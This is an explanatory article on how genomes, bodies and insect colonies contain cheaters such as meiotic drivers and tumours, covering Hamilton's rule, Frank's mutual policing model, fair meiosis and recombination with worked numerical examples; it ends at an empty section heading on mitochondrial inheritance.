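# Biological policing of cheaters in multicellular organisms, insect colonies and genomes

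## What cheating is and how cooperative systems contain it

Genes cooperate in a genome, cells in a body, and ants, bees, wasps and termites in colonies where only a few members breed. A member of any of these groups can sometimes leave more descendants by exploiting the others, and biologists have found mechanisms in all of them that limit this exploitation.

House mice carry one such exploiter on chromosome 17, a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype. In a male with a single copy, half the sperm carry the t haplotype, and it severely impairs the swimming of the other half. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that he passes it to 90 to 100% of his offspring instead of the expected half. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile. A tumour cell is a second exploiter. Mutations have freed it from the limits on cell division, and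 its descendants multiply at the expense of the body that feeds them. The third is a worker honeybee that lays an egg. She cannot mate, but unfertilised bee eggs develop into males, so she can still have a son for her nestmates to rear.

All three are cheaters, meaning genes, cells or individuals that gain from a cooperative group while reducing what they contribute to the others. The word implies no intention. Liu, West and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of manipulative cheating*, note that theorists usually picture a cheat as an individual that does less of the shared work, and show with models that selection can also favour cheats that manipulate their neighbours. The t haplotype resembles sabotage more than shirking. It is also a selfish genetic element, a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission at the expense of the rest of the genome. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish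 genetic elements*, date the first observations of such DNA to almost a century ago, though the idea drew wide attention only after two papers in *Nature* in 1980.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

A gene can spread by helping its carrier to reproduce, or by helping other carriers of the same gene. How far the second route is open depends on relatedness (r): how much more likely than average two individuals are to share a gene, relative to the population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (2022) gives the formula

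r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

where Q is the chance that the two individuals carry identical copies of the gene and Q̄ is the same chance for two members of the population picked at random. Strangers have an r of 0 and clones an r of 1. Full siblings usually have an r of 0.5, as do parent and child.

Male bees have no father, so a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to a full sister, 0.25 to a brother and 0.5 to her own son. She therefore passes on more of her genes by replacing a brother with a son. In a body, healthy cells are clones, so they lose nothing genetically by leaving reproduction to the cells that make eggs and sperm. A tumour's growth, however, depends on mutations that the eggs and sperm lack. Bourke (2023) points out in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that, at those places in the DNA, the tumour is unrelated to the genes the body will pass on.

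The biologist William Hamilton turned this reasoning into a rule in 1964. Natural selection favours helping when

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring.

Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, tested Hamilton's rule in these small birds, which often help feed another pair's chicks after losing their own nest. Each helper added on average 0.292 sons that survived to join the breeding population. Helpers' average relatedness to the brood was 0.16, so the weighted benefit was 0.16 × 0.292 = 0.0467, and a small gain in the survival of the chicks' father raised it to 0.0479. The loss to the helper was 0.0287 in the same units, because helping lowered its chance of living to the next season by an estimated 23 percentage points. The benefit exceeded the loss, as Hamilton's rule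 requires, even though the average helper was not closely related to the chicks.

The 95% confidence interval for the extra sons runs from 0.11 to 0.53, and at the bottom of that range the benefit would not cover the cost. The cost is also inferred. Helpers survived better than birds that had the chance to help and declined it. Hatchwell and colleagues attributed this to weak birds declining more often, and estimated the cost after allowing for that difference.

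### Selection within groups and between them

Genes are nested in genomes, genomes in cells, cells in bodies and, in the social insects, bodies in colonies. Evolutionary biologists call the steps that built this hierarchy major transitions. In each transition, units that had once reproduced independently joined into a larger unit, which created a new level at which units could cheat.

Within a group, selection favours cheaters, which benefit from the others' cooperation without contributing. But groups full of cheaters do badly against other groups. Suppose one group has 80 cooperators and 20 cheaters, and another has 20 cooperators and 80 cheaters. Cooperation benefits everyone in the group, so each cooperator leaves 4 offspring in the first group but only 1 in the second. Each cheater leaves one more offspring than a cooperator in the same group. After one generation, the share of cooperators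 falls from 80% to 76% in the first group and from 20% to 11% in the second. Across the whole population, however, it rises from 50% to 57%, because the first group produces 420 offspring and the second only 180.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators (counting itself), compared with 50% in the population, so its relatedness to the group is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. It adds 5 offspring to the group's total and gives up 1 of its own, and 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 it gives up. If both groups had started with 50 of each type, relatedness would have been zero and the cooperators would have dropped to 42%.

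Biologists have argued for decades over whether selection between groups and selection through kin are one process under two names. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) review 94 studies of the question and argue that translating one set of equations into the other does not settle what causes evolutionary change. Biologists agree on the arithmetic, in which cooperation lasts if cooperators mostly benefit other cooperators, or if something removes the advantage cheaters have inside the group.

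### Shared interest and enforcement

The first of these conditions amounts to shared interest, which most often comes from kinship. The cells of a body that grows from a single fertilised egg are about as closely related as possible. Shared inheritance is another source, because genes that can be passed on only in the same egg do well or badly together, whether or not they resemble one another.

The other route is enforcement, which is any evolved action or arrangement that reduces selfish behaviour within a cooperative group. Policing is enforcement by other group members, which remove cheaters or their products or block their success. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs laid by other workers. In self-enforcement, the mechanism is inside the potential cheater, as when a cell with damaged DNA kills itself. A cell gains no offspring by dying, so self-enforcement can evolve only where the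 survivors are kin.

*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reviewed cooperation from genomes up to partnerships between species and concluded that shared interest is rarely enough to sustain it. The project had started from the opposite assumption, according to a post about the paper on Springer Nature's Research Communities site. Many biologists have thought that cooperation rests mainly on shared interest, arguing that genes in the same genome depend on the same body and none of them gains by harming it. Cases like the human genome changed the researchers' minds. About half of it derives from transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places. They share the body's fate as fully as any gene does, but sexual reproduction keeps moving them into new lineages, so an element that copies itself fast enough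 can spread while harming every body it passes through.

Ågren and colleagues argue that shared fate still matters because it gives the members something to protect. They show this with a model of early replicating molecules inside a primitive cell, adapted from Steven Frank's earlier model of policing. Each molecule can take extra replication for itself, which harms the cell, or spend some of its time blocking others from doing so. If blocking isn't possible, selfish replication evolves and the cell suffers, whether or not the molecules share a fate. If blocking is possible, it spreads until no selfish replication remains, provided that a unit of blocking is no more of a burden than the replication it displaces. They then altered the model so that blocking still divided replication fairly among the molecules but no longer repaired the damage to the cell. Blocking could now evolve only if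 relatedness exceeded 1, which is impossible. In this model, then, the common interest cannot stop cheating directly, but it is necessary for enforcement to evolve.

They built five more models, for systems that include early cancers, animal groups and flowers robbed of nectar, and found conditions that favour enforcement in every one. This shows that enforcement can evolve easily, but it is weaker evidence of how often it has evolved, because the researchers chose which examples to model, and high costs prevented or weakened enforcement in some of the models.

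Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist who studies social insects, thinks enforcement played a much smaller part in the origins of bodies and colonies. Bodies began as clones and insect colonies as the families of strictly monogamous pairs. In Boomsma's account, neither had any conflict to resolve at the start, and worker policing came later and refined a system that already worked. Bourke accepts this for bodies but doubts it for colonies, because relatedness can fall in a colony but not in a clone. A daughter that stays home to help may later replace her mother as queen, and her sisters would then be rearing nieces and nephews, to which they are less closely related than to siblings.

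### Choosing partners and changing them

Ågren and colleagues also offer an exact definition of enforcement. Suppose an individual deals with n partners. Partner i has a level of selfishness zᵢ, and βᵢ is the weight of that partner in the individual's affairs. The selfishness that the individual experiences is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ

An investment counts as enforcement if it lowers y, the weighted average selfishness of an individual's partners, and evolved at least partly for that reason. Partner choice lowers y by changing the weights, and partner manipulation lowers it by making partners less selfish. For example, if two equally weighted partners have selfishness 0.2 and 0.8, y is 0.5. Having nine-tenths of interactions with the less selfish partner lowers y to 0.26, while forcing the more selfish partner to behave like the other lowers it to 0.2.

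The bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria in a light organ, practises partner choice by keeping out strains that put their energy into growth and produce no light. Workers of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* practise manipulation when they pin down a nestmate challenging the breeding female. The definition's clause about why the behaviour evolved also excludes some cases from enforcement, such as a worker destroying a rival's egg purely to further her own reproduction, although the colony may benefit just as much.

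Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, agreed that enforcement is central but objected that the term was defined too broadly. They argued that in everyday language enforcement means manipulation by force, which benefits the actor at the receiver's expense. They also wanted to distinguish firmly between making others cooperate by harming them and by rewarding them. Ågren, Davies and Foster, in a *Reply to* the two critics, answered that the everyday definition would include predators and parasites. On harm and reward, they replied that a host can favour its useful gut microbes by feeding them or by poisoning their competitors, with the same effect on which microbes prosper.

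The reply is persuasive on the first point. A definition based on force would also exclude fair meiosis, the equal sharing of genes among eggs and sperm, which prevents cheating without harming anyone. On the second point, the critics have a stronger case than the reply suggests. Harm and reward may have the same effect on the cheater but still differ in how much they burden the enforcer or whether the target can retaliate. And if choosing partners, rewarding them and punishing them all count as enforcement, finding enforcement at every level of life is less surprising.

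### Why working enforcement is hard to see

When policing works, the cheating it suppresses is hard to observe. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome ruins sperm carrying a Y, so more than 80% of a male's offspring can be daughters. Presgraves and colleagues report that biologists rarely see this happen because a suppressor gene elsewhere in the genome switches off the selfish one. Suppression can also evolve quickly, which leaves little time to observe the damage. American populations of a related fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, evolved a way to silence one newly arrived transposable element in less than 40 years.

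Crosses between populations can reveal selfish genes that are normally suppressed. A population that has never been exposed to a particular selfish gene has no suppressor for it, so the gene may escape control in hybrid offspring. The monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* looks normal in the wild, but when botanists cross it with a close relative, some of the hybrids have deformed anthers and make no pollen. The cause is a gene in the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments. Mitochondria are inherited only through the mother, so making pollen does not help the gene spread.

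In animal societies, researchers can stop a cooperator from cooperating and watch the response. When experimenters prevented helpers of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian bird, from helping, the breeding males punished them. *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders* (2023) describes a stricter test, which manipulated both the subordinates' helping and the dominant breeders' attacks. The breeders attacked subordinates that had been idle, and the subordinates then worked harder, but not when the experimenters blocked the attacks. Without blocking the attacks, the experimenters could not have ruled out that the subordinates were just making up for missed work.

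Cases where control of cheating fails in nature provide a third kind of evidence. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by raising them in special cells. In some stingless bees the larvae determine their own caste, and about a fifth of the females become queens, far more than a colony can use. The workers kill the surplus queens as soon as they emerge. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial tumour that spreads from one animal to another, apparently because their immune genes vary too little for them to reject foreign tissue. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments because the species and populations also differ in other ways.

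Peace within a group is not proof of hidden enforcement, and some experiments have looked for punishment and found none. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* (2017) describes an experiment on pairs of females that were nursing their young together. Researchers removed one female for 4 or 12 hours, leaving her partner with all the pups, and the partner did not punish her when she returned.

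## When policing evolves: the mutual policing model

Policing takes time and energy that a group member could have spent on its own offspring, while the whole group shares the benefit. A member that leaves the work to others therefore does better than neighbours that police, just as a cheater does better than neighbours that cooperate. In 1995, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank published a simple model of how policing can spread anyway. *Revisiting Frank 1995*, a 2019 interview from Reflections on Papers Past, traces the model to Frank's work on parasites. A parasite that exploits its host faster than its neighbours do gets a larger share of the host, but this harms the host and eventually all the parasites inside it.

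### Competition without police

The starting point is a group whose members compete for a shared resource. Each member has a competitiveness z, and the average in its group is Z. Its fitness, or reproductive success, is

w = (z/Z)(1 − Z)

The term 1 − Z is the group's output as a fraction of the maximum, which falls as members compete harder. The term z/Z is the member's share relative to the average, so a member twice as competitive as the average gets twice the average share. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which each member gains by taking more, which shrinks the total.

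To find where competitiveness settles, first multiply out the equation to get w = z/Z − z. Then suppose that a gene makes its carrier slightly more competitive. Relatives in the group tend to carry the same gene, so Z rises by r times the increase in z. Here r is a member's relatedness to its whole group, including itself, which makes it 0.1 in a group of ten strangers. The slope of fitness is

dw/dz = 1/Z − rz/Z² − 1

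Competitiveness stops changing when this slope is zero and everyone is alike, so that z = Z. The equation then reduces to (1 − r)/z = 1, or

z = 1 − r

If relatedness (r) is 0.3, competitiveness settles at 0.7 and the group produces 30% of its potential output. Clones do not compete, and a group of ten unrelated individuals loses 90% of its potential output to competition.

### Adding police

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argued that self-restraint among kin was not enough to explain complex societies, and added a second trait. Each member invests an amount a in policing, at a cost of c per unit, and the group's average investment is A. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, gives the fitness of a member as

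w = [A − ca + (1 − A)z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

The first bracket is the member's share. Policing controls a fraction A of the interactions in the group, and in those everyone gets an equal share, as in fair meiosis. In the other interactions members still compete, and the member gets z/Z as before. Its own policing reduces its share by ca. The second bracket is the group's output, which is now reduced only by the competition that policing fails to stop.

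Suppose that nobody polices, r is 0.3 and competitiveness has settled at 0.7. A mutant appears that invests 0.1 in policing and loses 0.25 of its share per unit invested. Some of its groupmates carry the same gene, so average policing in its group is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The group's output rises from 0.3 to 1 − (0.97 × 0.7) = 0.321. The mutant loses 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5% of its share, which leaves it with 0.975 × 0.321 = 0.313. Individuals in groups without policing get 0.3, so policing spreads.

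Now put the same mutant in a population where r is 0.8. Members already restrain themselves to a competitiveness of 0.2, and output is 0.8. The mutant's group does better, at 0.816, but after paying for its policing the mutant has only 0.796, and policing dies out. For small investments the general condition for policing to spread is

r < 1 − c

In Frank's equation, low relatedness favors policing, even though policing benefits the group, because less related groups have more competition for policing to suppress. Low relatedness also has two other effects, which cancel exactly. A policing gene has fewer copies in the group to benefit, but the loss from policing is also smaller, because 2.5% of a poor group's output is less than 2.5% of a rich group's.

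Once policing starts to spread in this model, it increases until it is complete. In the first example, each member's fitness rises from 0.3 to 0.75, which is the full output minus the fitness lost to policing. Yet underlying competitiveness also rises, from 0.7 to about 3.1, because competing does not directly reduce a member's fitness and members have to compete harder to gain anything from the interactions that escape control. Any value above 1 would wipe out the group's output if policing stopped. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface.

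This escalation depends partly on the assumption that competing carries no fitness penalty. When Frank added a penalty for competing to the one for policing, policing often settled at an intermediate level. Competitiveness tended to rise at first and then decline as policing became strong, because most competitive effort was then wasted.

### Changing what policing costs

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, objected that in Frank's model, policing reduces an individual's fitness less where selfishness is common. In the example above, policing lowers the mutant's fitness by 0.008 when r is 0.3 and by 0.020 when r is 0.8, although the mutant does the same amount of policing in both cases. An animal that attacks cheaters for an hour probably uses the same energy whether its group is doing well or badly. When El Mouden and colleagues removed this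 assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

A small change to the example shows why. If policing takes a flat 0.025 from the mutant, whatever its group produces, the mutant ends up with 0.296 at r = 0.3, and policing no longer spreads. With a flat deduction of c per unit, policing spreads only if r(1 − r) > c. If c is 0.1, r must be between about 0.11 and 0.89. Below that range, too little of the benefit reaches the mutant and its kin, and above it, there is too little competition to suppress.

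Frank also assumed that policing recovers everything the group loses to selfishness. This is generous, because an egg takes resources to produce even if other workers eat it. El Mouden and colleagues found that full policing cannot evolve without this assumption, and that large groups and competition between kin disfavor policing. If relatives stay close together and compete for the same places to live, the extra offspring of a well-policed group partly displace one another.

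Policing was easier to maintain than to establish in their models, so a species that polices today may have started doing so under different conditions, perhaps in smaller groups.

Policing evolves more easily under other assumptions about what the police give up. In Ågren and colleagues' model of replicating molecules, the police forgo selfish replication, and the limit on this sacrifice is the same at every level of relatedness short of complete. The effect of relatedness on policing therefore depends heavily on what the police give up, which has to be measured in real groups.

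### Relatedness and the pace of evolution

In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) explicitly modeled two genes, one affecting competitiveness and the other policing. Policing could begin to evolve if its cost was below 0.5 in families of full siblings (r = 0.5) and below 0.75 in families of half-siblings (r = 0.25), the same thresholds that Frank's condition predicts.

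When they held competitiveness fixed, however, higher relatedness made policing easier to evolve. For small investments, their conditions amount to

rz > c(1 − z)

With z fixed at 0.7 and c at 0.25, policing evolves only if r is greater than about 0.11. Selection between families favours policing because it raises the family's output, but selection within families always works against members that contribute to it. Policing therefore evolves through kin selection, as altruism does. Low relatedness helps only indirectly, by intensifying competition so that suppressing it brings a much larger benefit.

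Brandvain and Wade also doubted that populations would often reach the full policing that Frank's model predicts. Many combinations of the two traits are stable for long periods, including mixtures of police and "civilians", which benefit from policing without contributing to it. New mutations can shift a population out of these stable states, but only if they arise in the right order. This takes roughly the inverse square of the mutation rate, or about ten billion generations if suitable mutations arise at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per generation. Few species would last that long, so species should differ widely in how much they police.

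Evolution toward complete policing takes a very long time and requires two traits to evolve together. Enforcement can evolve much faster, as it did in the fruit flies that silenced a new transposable element.

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, looked for the predicted link between relatedness and policing in the 26 cantons of Switzerland. Each canton runs its own police force under the same federal criminal code. The stand-in for relatedness was an index of similarity, which was higher in cantons with fewer inhabitants and a smaller share of foreigners. Cantons that scored higher on this index spent less per head on police (correlation −0.54) and had less crime after allowing for that spending (−0.81).

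This is weak support for the model because the index does not measure kinship and the cantons differ in many other ways. Geneva, which is mostly urban, spent about 790 francs per head and recorded 141 crimes per 1,000 people, while rural Appenzell Innerrhoden spent about 240 francs and recorded 27. City life alone could explain both differences.

### Who pays for policing

Some policing can evolve even if it doesn't improve the group's output. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, notes that honeybee workers can gain by eating each other's eggs because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Punishment that brings the punisher no immediate benefit is harder to explain, so Frank built a model of ostracism with two periods. In the first, cooperative members can expel selfish ones at a loss to themselves. In the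 second, the remaining members live in a more cooperative group, whether or not they helped with the expulsions. Theorists call it second-order free-riding when members cooperate but leave others to punish those who don't.

Ostracism can still spread from nothing if

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

where c is again the cost of policing, d is the cost of cooperating, and K is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With d = 0.4, r = 0.1 and K = 1, the cost of policing has to be below 0.5. If the second period counts for twice as much, the limit doubles to 1. Part of the benefit returns to the police and their relatives through the success of their own group, which is enough to support some investment in punishment. Second-order free-riders still do better than the police within any one group.

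Members also differ in strength, and in Frank's 1996 model small differences have large effects. Suppose half the members of each group have 7.5% more resources than average, half have 7.5% less, and each unit of policing uses up 0.1 units of resources. The stronger members each invest 1.5 units in policing, twice the group average, and the weaker members invest nothing. A strong member starts with 1.075 units of resources and uses 0.15 on policing, which leaves 0.925, the same amount a weak member starts with. All members therefore end up with the same fitness.

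The division of labour is sharpest when policing takes few resources, because a small surplus then supports more of it. Frank adds that strong individuals can control others more easily and may have more to gain if they do most of the group's breeding. The calculation assumes that members adjust their policing to their own strength, and it relies on numerical solutions. For larger differences in strength, Frank only conjectures that members below some threshold would contribute nothing.

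### What makes policing cheap

In all these models, policing can fail to evolve if it greatly reduces the enforcers' fitness, so much depends on whether a group has a way to police with little loss of fitness. Ågren and colleagues suggest that various forms of enforcement may arise in a cooperative system over evolutionary time until one appears that meets this condition. This is more likely when one party has much more power than the other. Fig wasps, for example, develop inside the fruit of the fig trees they pollinate, and a tree can abort a fruit if the mother wasp laid her eggs there without pollinating it. The larvae cannot retaliate. In fig species that abort such fruit more readily, more of the wasps carry pollen.

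A majority may be able to suppress a cheater even when no individual is powerful enough to do so alone. In an insect colony, a worker that lays eggs faces many others that can eat them, and each of the others has to do only a little. However, El Mouden and colleagues found that large groups disfavour policing. Each member of a larger group can do less of the work, but it also gets back a smaller share of the benefit it creates.

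Policing can also reuse traits that evolved for something else. A bumblebee that finds too little nectar on a plant may leave, remember the plant and not come back. The bee already needs a memory for good feeding places, so penalising a plant with little nectar takes almost no extra effort.

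## Fair meiosis: giving every gene an equal chance

In Frank's model, policing gives every member of a group an equal share, so members gain nothing by competing harder. Sexual organisms have long had a mechanism that does this for genes during meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs, sperm and spores.

Most cells in an animal hold two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. The two may carry different versions of a gene, called alleles. A gamete (a sperm or egg) receives only one chromosome of each pair. In the account given by Okasha (2012) in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, the cell first duplicates every chromosome. The maternal and paternal chromosomes of each pair then line up, break at matching points and exchange pieces (crossing over, or recombination). Two rounds of division then produce four cells, each with a single set of chromosomes.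 Two of the four carry the mother's allele and two the father's, so each allele has an even chance of entering any gamete.

When meiosis gives both alleles an equal chance, an allele can gain only by raising the animal's total number of successful gametes, which benefits all the animal's other genes too. Suppose an animal carries alleles A and a, and leaves 120 successful gametes, 60 of them with A. A mutation that gives A 90% of the gametes but cuts the total to 100 raises A's copies from 60 to 90, so it can spread even though it harms the animal. If meiosis holds the split at half, the same harm lowers A's copies from 60 to 50.

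The biologist Egbert Leigh made this argument in 1971, and in 1977 he explained why the split usually stays even. A driver is a gene that gets into more than half of the gametes. Genes on other chromosomes gain nothing from this, but they lose if the driver harms the body they share, and they vastly outnumber it. Leigh compared them to a parliament that stops a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest.

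### The veil of ignorance

Okasha compares meiosis to a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member they will be. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off members. The economist John Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of becoming anyone, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

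Okasha argues that Harsanyi's version fits meiosis better. Under fair meiosis, an allele's expected number of copies is half the total number of gametes, so whatever raises the total also raises the allele's expected success. Critics of Harsanyi object that there is no obvious way to measure different people's welfare on one scale and average it. This objection doesn't apply to the biological version, because gene copies can be counted.

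*The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (Queller and Strassmann, 2013) extended the idea beyond meiosis. Hamilton had expected organisms to evolve ever finer discrimination between close and distant kin, according to *Ignorance is sometimes bliss* (2013), an article from the two biologists' university, WashU. Queller and Strassmann argue that organisms often lack the information to do this, which limits favouritism.

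Banded mongooses provide some experimental support. Females in a group give birth at the same time and cannot tell whose pups are whose. *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave extra food to half of the pregnant females. After the births, these females gave extra care to the smaller pups of the other mothers, which reduced the inequality between the pups.

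However, Faria and Gardner (2020) showed in *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?* that hiding relatedness raises average cooperation only if cooperation increases with relatedness at a diminishing rate. If it increases at an accelerating rate, hiding relatedness lowers the average, because the group loses more help between close kin than it gains between distant kin.

### How drivers beat the lottery

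Many drivers enter half the gametes, as they would under fair meiosis, and then disable the other half. Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, distinguish two designs. A poison–antidote driver makes a poison that spreads between cells and an antidote that stays in the cell that made it. A killer–target driver attacks only cells with a particular target sequence, which its own chromosome lacks.

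The mouse t haplotype disables rival sperm with a poison and protects its own with an antidote. Males pass it to as many as 99% of their offspring, while females pass it to only the usual half, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*.

Segregation Distorter is a killer–target driver in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Its killer is a partly duplicated gene, and its target is a block of repeated DNA called Responder. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025) explains that only chromosomes with more than 100 of the repeats are vulnerable. Sperm with a vulnerable chromosome fail to package their DNA properly. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* reports that carrier males pass the driver to most, if not all, of their offspring.

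Fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, has a family of spore-killing genes called *wtf*, described in *A large gene family in fission yeast encodes spore killers* (2017). A single *wtf* driver gene encodes both a poison and an antidote. *S. pombe wtf drivers use dual transcriptional regulation and selective protein exclusion* (2022) found that all four spores from a meiosis are exposed to the poison, but only those that inherit the gene have enough antidote to survive.

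Killing rivals is not always enough for a driver to spread. If the harm falls equally on carriers of one and two copies, Madgwick and Wolf's condition is

(1 + e)(1 − s) > 1

where e is the driver's transmission advantage (0 for a fair split, 1 if it enters every surviving gamete) and s is the fraction of viable gametes lost. A male mouse has sperm to spare, so the surviving sperm can fertilise the eggs that the disabled ones would have reached. In this case s is small and the driver gains almost the full advantage. A yeast cell that loses two of its four spores has e = 1 and s = 0.5, and the left side equals exactly 1. A rare driver then gains nothing unless the deaths help the survivors, for example by leaving them more food.

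A chromosome can gain an advantage during egg formation without killing. Female meiosis in animals produces one egg and three cells that are discarded, so a chromosome benefits by getting into the egg more than half the time. The centromere, where the cell attaches the fibres that pull chromosomes apart, has the most influence on whether it succeeds. In hybrids between the monkeyflowers *Mimulus guttatus* and *Mimulus nasutus*, a driver linked to an unusually large centromere region gets into 98% of the eggs, according to *Adaptations for centromere function in meiosis*.

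The system in which only one of the four products of meiosis becomes an egg may itself have begun with selfish genes. Haig (2010), in *Games in Tetrads*, calculates that a parent gains from aborting three of the products only if the survivor then does more than four times as well. A gene in the survivor gains if the survivor does more than twice as well, because on average two of the four products would have carried that gene anyway.

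Small families make drivers hard to detect in humans. Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, searched a large database of Utah family trees and found a family with two sons for every daughter, a pattern consistent with a driving Y chromosome.

### How far a driver spreads

Suppose carriers of one copy are healthy and pass the driver to a fraction k of their offspring, whether they are male or female, while two copies are lethal. Let p be the driver's frequency among the gametes. If mating is random, p² of the zygotes (fertilised eggs) have two copies and die, and 2p(1 − p) have one. The driver's frequency in the next generation is

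p′ = 2p(1 − p)k / (1 − p²) = 2kp / (1 + p)

The frequency stops changing when 1 + p = 2k, or

p = 2k − 1

If a driver enters 90% of a carrier's gametes (k = 0.9), its frequency among gametes settles at 0.8. At that frequency, 64% of zygotes have two copies and die, 32% have one copy and 4% have none. Carriers therefore make up eight-ninths of the survivors, and the driver's frequency in their generation's gametes is again 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. A driver that starts in one gamete in a thousand exceeds a frequency of 50% within 13 generations. With fair meiosis, k is 0.5 and selection removes the lethal gene.

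In *Mendel's First Law*, Veller (2022) gives a more general version, in which two copies of the driver reduce fitness by a fraction s. The driver settles at a frequency of (2k − 1)/s if this is less than 1, and the population loses (2k − 1)²/s of its fitness. A driver that does less harm to each victim can therefore do more harm overall. With k = 0.6, a lethal driver settles at 0.2 and reduces the population's fitness by 4%. If two copies only halve fitness, the driver settles at 0.4 and reduces the population's fitness by 8%.

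The t haplotype drives only in males, which limits the damage. If k = 0.9 in males and meiosis is fair in females, the earlier calculation for a lethal driver gives a t frequency of 60% in sperm and 33% in eggs, and 20% of zygotes die.

Breeding experiments confirm that the t haplotype can be this harmful. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that litters are 40% smaller when both parents are carriers than when only one is, with about four pups instead of seven. With fair inheritance, only a quarter of the embryos would have two copies and die. If fathers pass on the t haplotype 90% of the time, the expected loss is 45%.

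Yet carriers of the t haplotype are rare in the wild, according to *Genomic resources for wild populations of the house mouse*, and Segregation Distorter stays below 10% in each fly population. The calculation omits genes that silence drivers, and it assumes that disabling half a male's sperm does not reduce his fertility. If females mate with several males, a carrier's reduced supply of working sperm competes with other males' full supply.

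### Recombination as a defence

Segregation Distorter needs its killer gene to be on the same chromosome as a Responder that resists the killer. Crossing over between the two can put the killer on a chromosome with a vulnerable Responder, and that chromosome then destroys itself. *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation* calls these "suicide" combinations.

Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, proposed that recombination evolved partly because it breaks up drivers. They showed that selection favours genes that increase crossing over. A gene on another chromosome does not share the driver's advantage, but its copies often end up in offspring that the driver harms. If the gene separates the driver's parts by increasing crossing over, more of its copies end up in healthy offspring.

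Drivers can escape this defence through inversions, which are flipped stretches of chromosome that can no longer cross over normally with their partners. Four inversions hold the t haplotype together, and *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* notes that inversions also lock the parts of Segregation Distorter together. The escape can last, as Madgwick and Wolf put the t haplotype at over two million years old and Segregation Distorter at over one million. The X and Y chromosomes don't recombine along most of their length, which leaves them open to drivers that attack the other sex chromosome. Recombination is also little use against a wtf gene, because its poison and antidote come from the same stretch of DNA.

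Crossing over can also make the location of a driver's second copy unpredictable. When a carrier's cell divides into four, two of them have the driver. If the driver is next to the centromere, the two copies go to sister cells, the pair formed together in the second division, so the driver could attack the other two cells without destroying its own copy. A single crossover between the driver and the centromere moves the second copy from the sister cell into one of the other two. Haig calculates that if the sisters differ in two-thirds of meioses, the second copy is equally likely to be in any of the three other cells, so attacking by position is no better than attacking at random.

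However, selection doesn't necessarily favour this protection. In Haig's models of drivers that attack by position and persist alongside their rivals, selection on unlinked genes changes the pattern of crossing over in ways that make the driver more common. Unlinked genes benefit in these models because cells do better on average when the driver hits a rival than when it hits its own copy.

### When exact fairness is stable

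Selection can favour a gene that biases meiosis towards a close neighbour on the same chromosome, because the two tend to be inherited together. In 1985 the theorist Ilan Eshel showed that genes on other chromosomes face the opposite pressure. In Eshel's model, a mutation in one of these genes spreads if it brings meiosis closer to an even split, and disappears if it moves meiosis further away. An even split is therefore stable as long as most of the genes that can affect it are not linked to the gene in dispute.

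Eshel assumed that a bias would be the same in males and females. Úbeda and Haig (2005), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, found no natural case of drive in which this was true, and dropped the assumption. They considered a gene with two alleles where individuals with one of each are the healthiest. If the alleles are equally common, fair meiosis gives half the offspring two copies of the same allele, but if all sperm carried one allele and all eggs the other, all offspring would have one of each.

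In one model, genes that bias meiosis in opposite directions in the two sexes can invade a population with fair meiosis, and the arrangement is stable when the bias is complete in both sexes. At least 57 species of flowering plants have this arrangement, including some evening primroses.

Úbeda and Haig suggest several reasons why unfair meiosis is so rare. Unless it matters which parent supplied which allele, a mutation has to bias sperm and eggs in opposite directions to gain an advantage, and even then the advantage is tiny while the mutation is rare. Biasing sperm usually means destroying some, which can reduce fertility. A chromosome that never passes through sperm can also accumulate mutations that harm males. These explanations are plausible, but they depend on factors that Eshel's proof leaves out, and Úbeda and Haig conclude that biologists do not fully understand why fair meiosis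 is so common.

### Inheriting mitochondria from one parent

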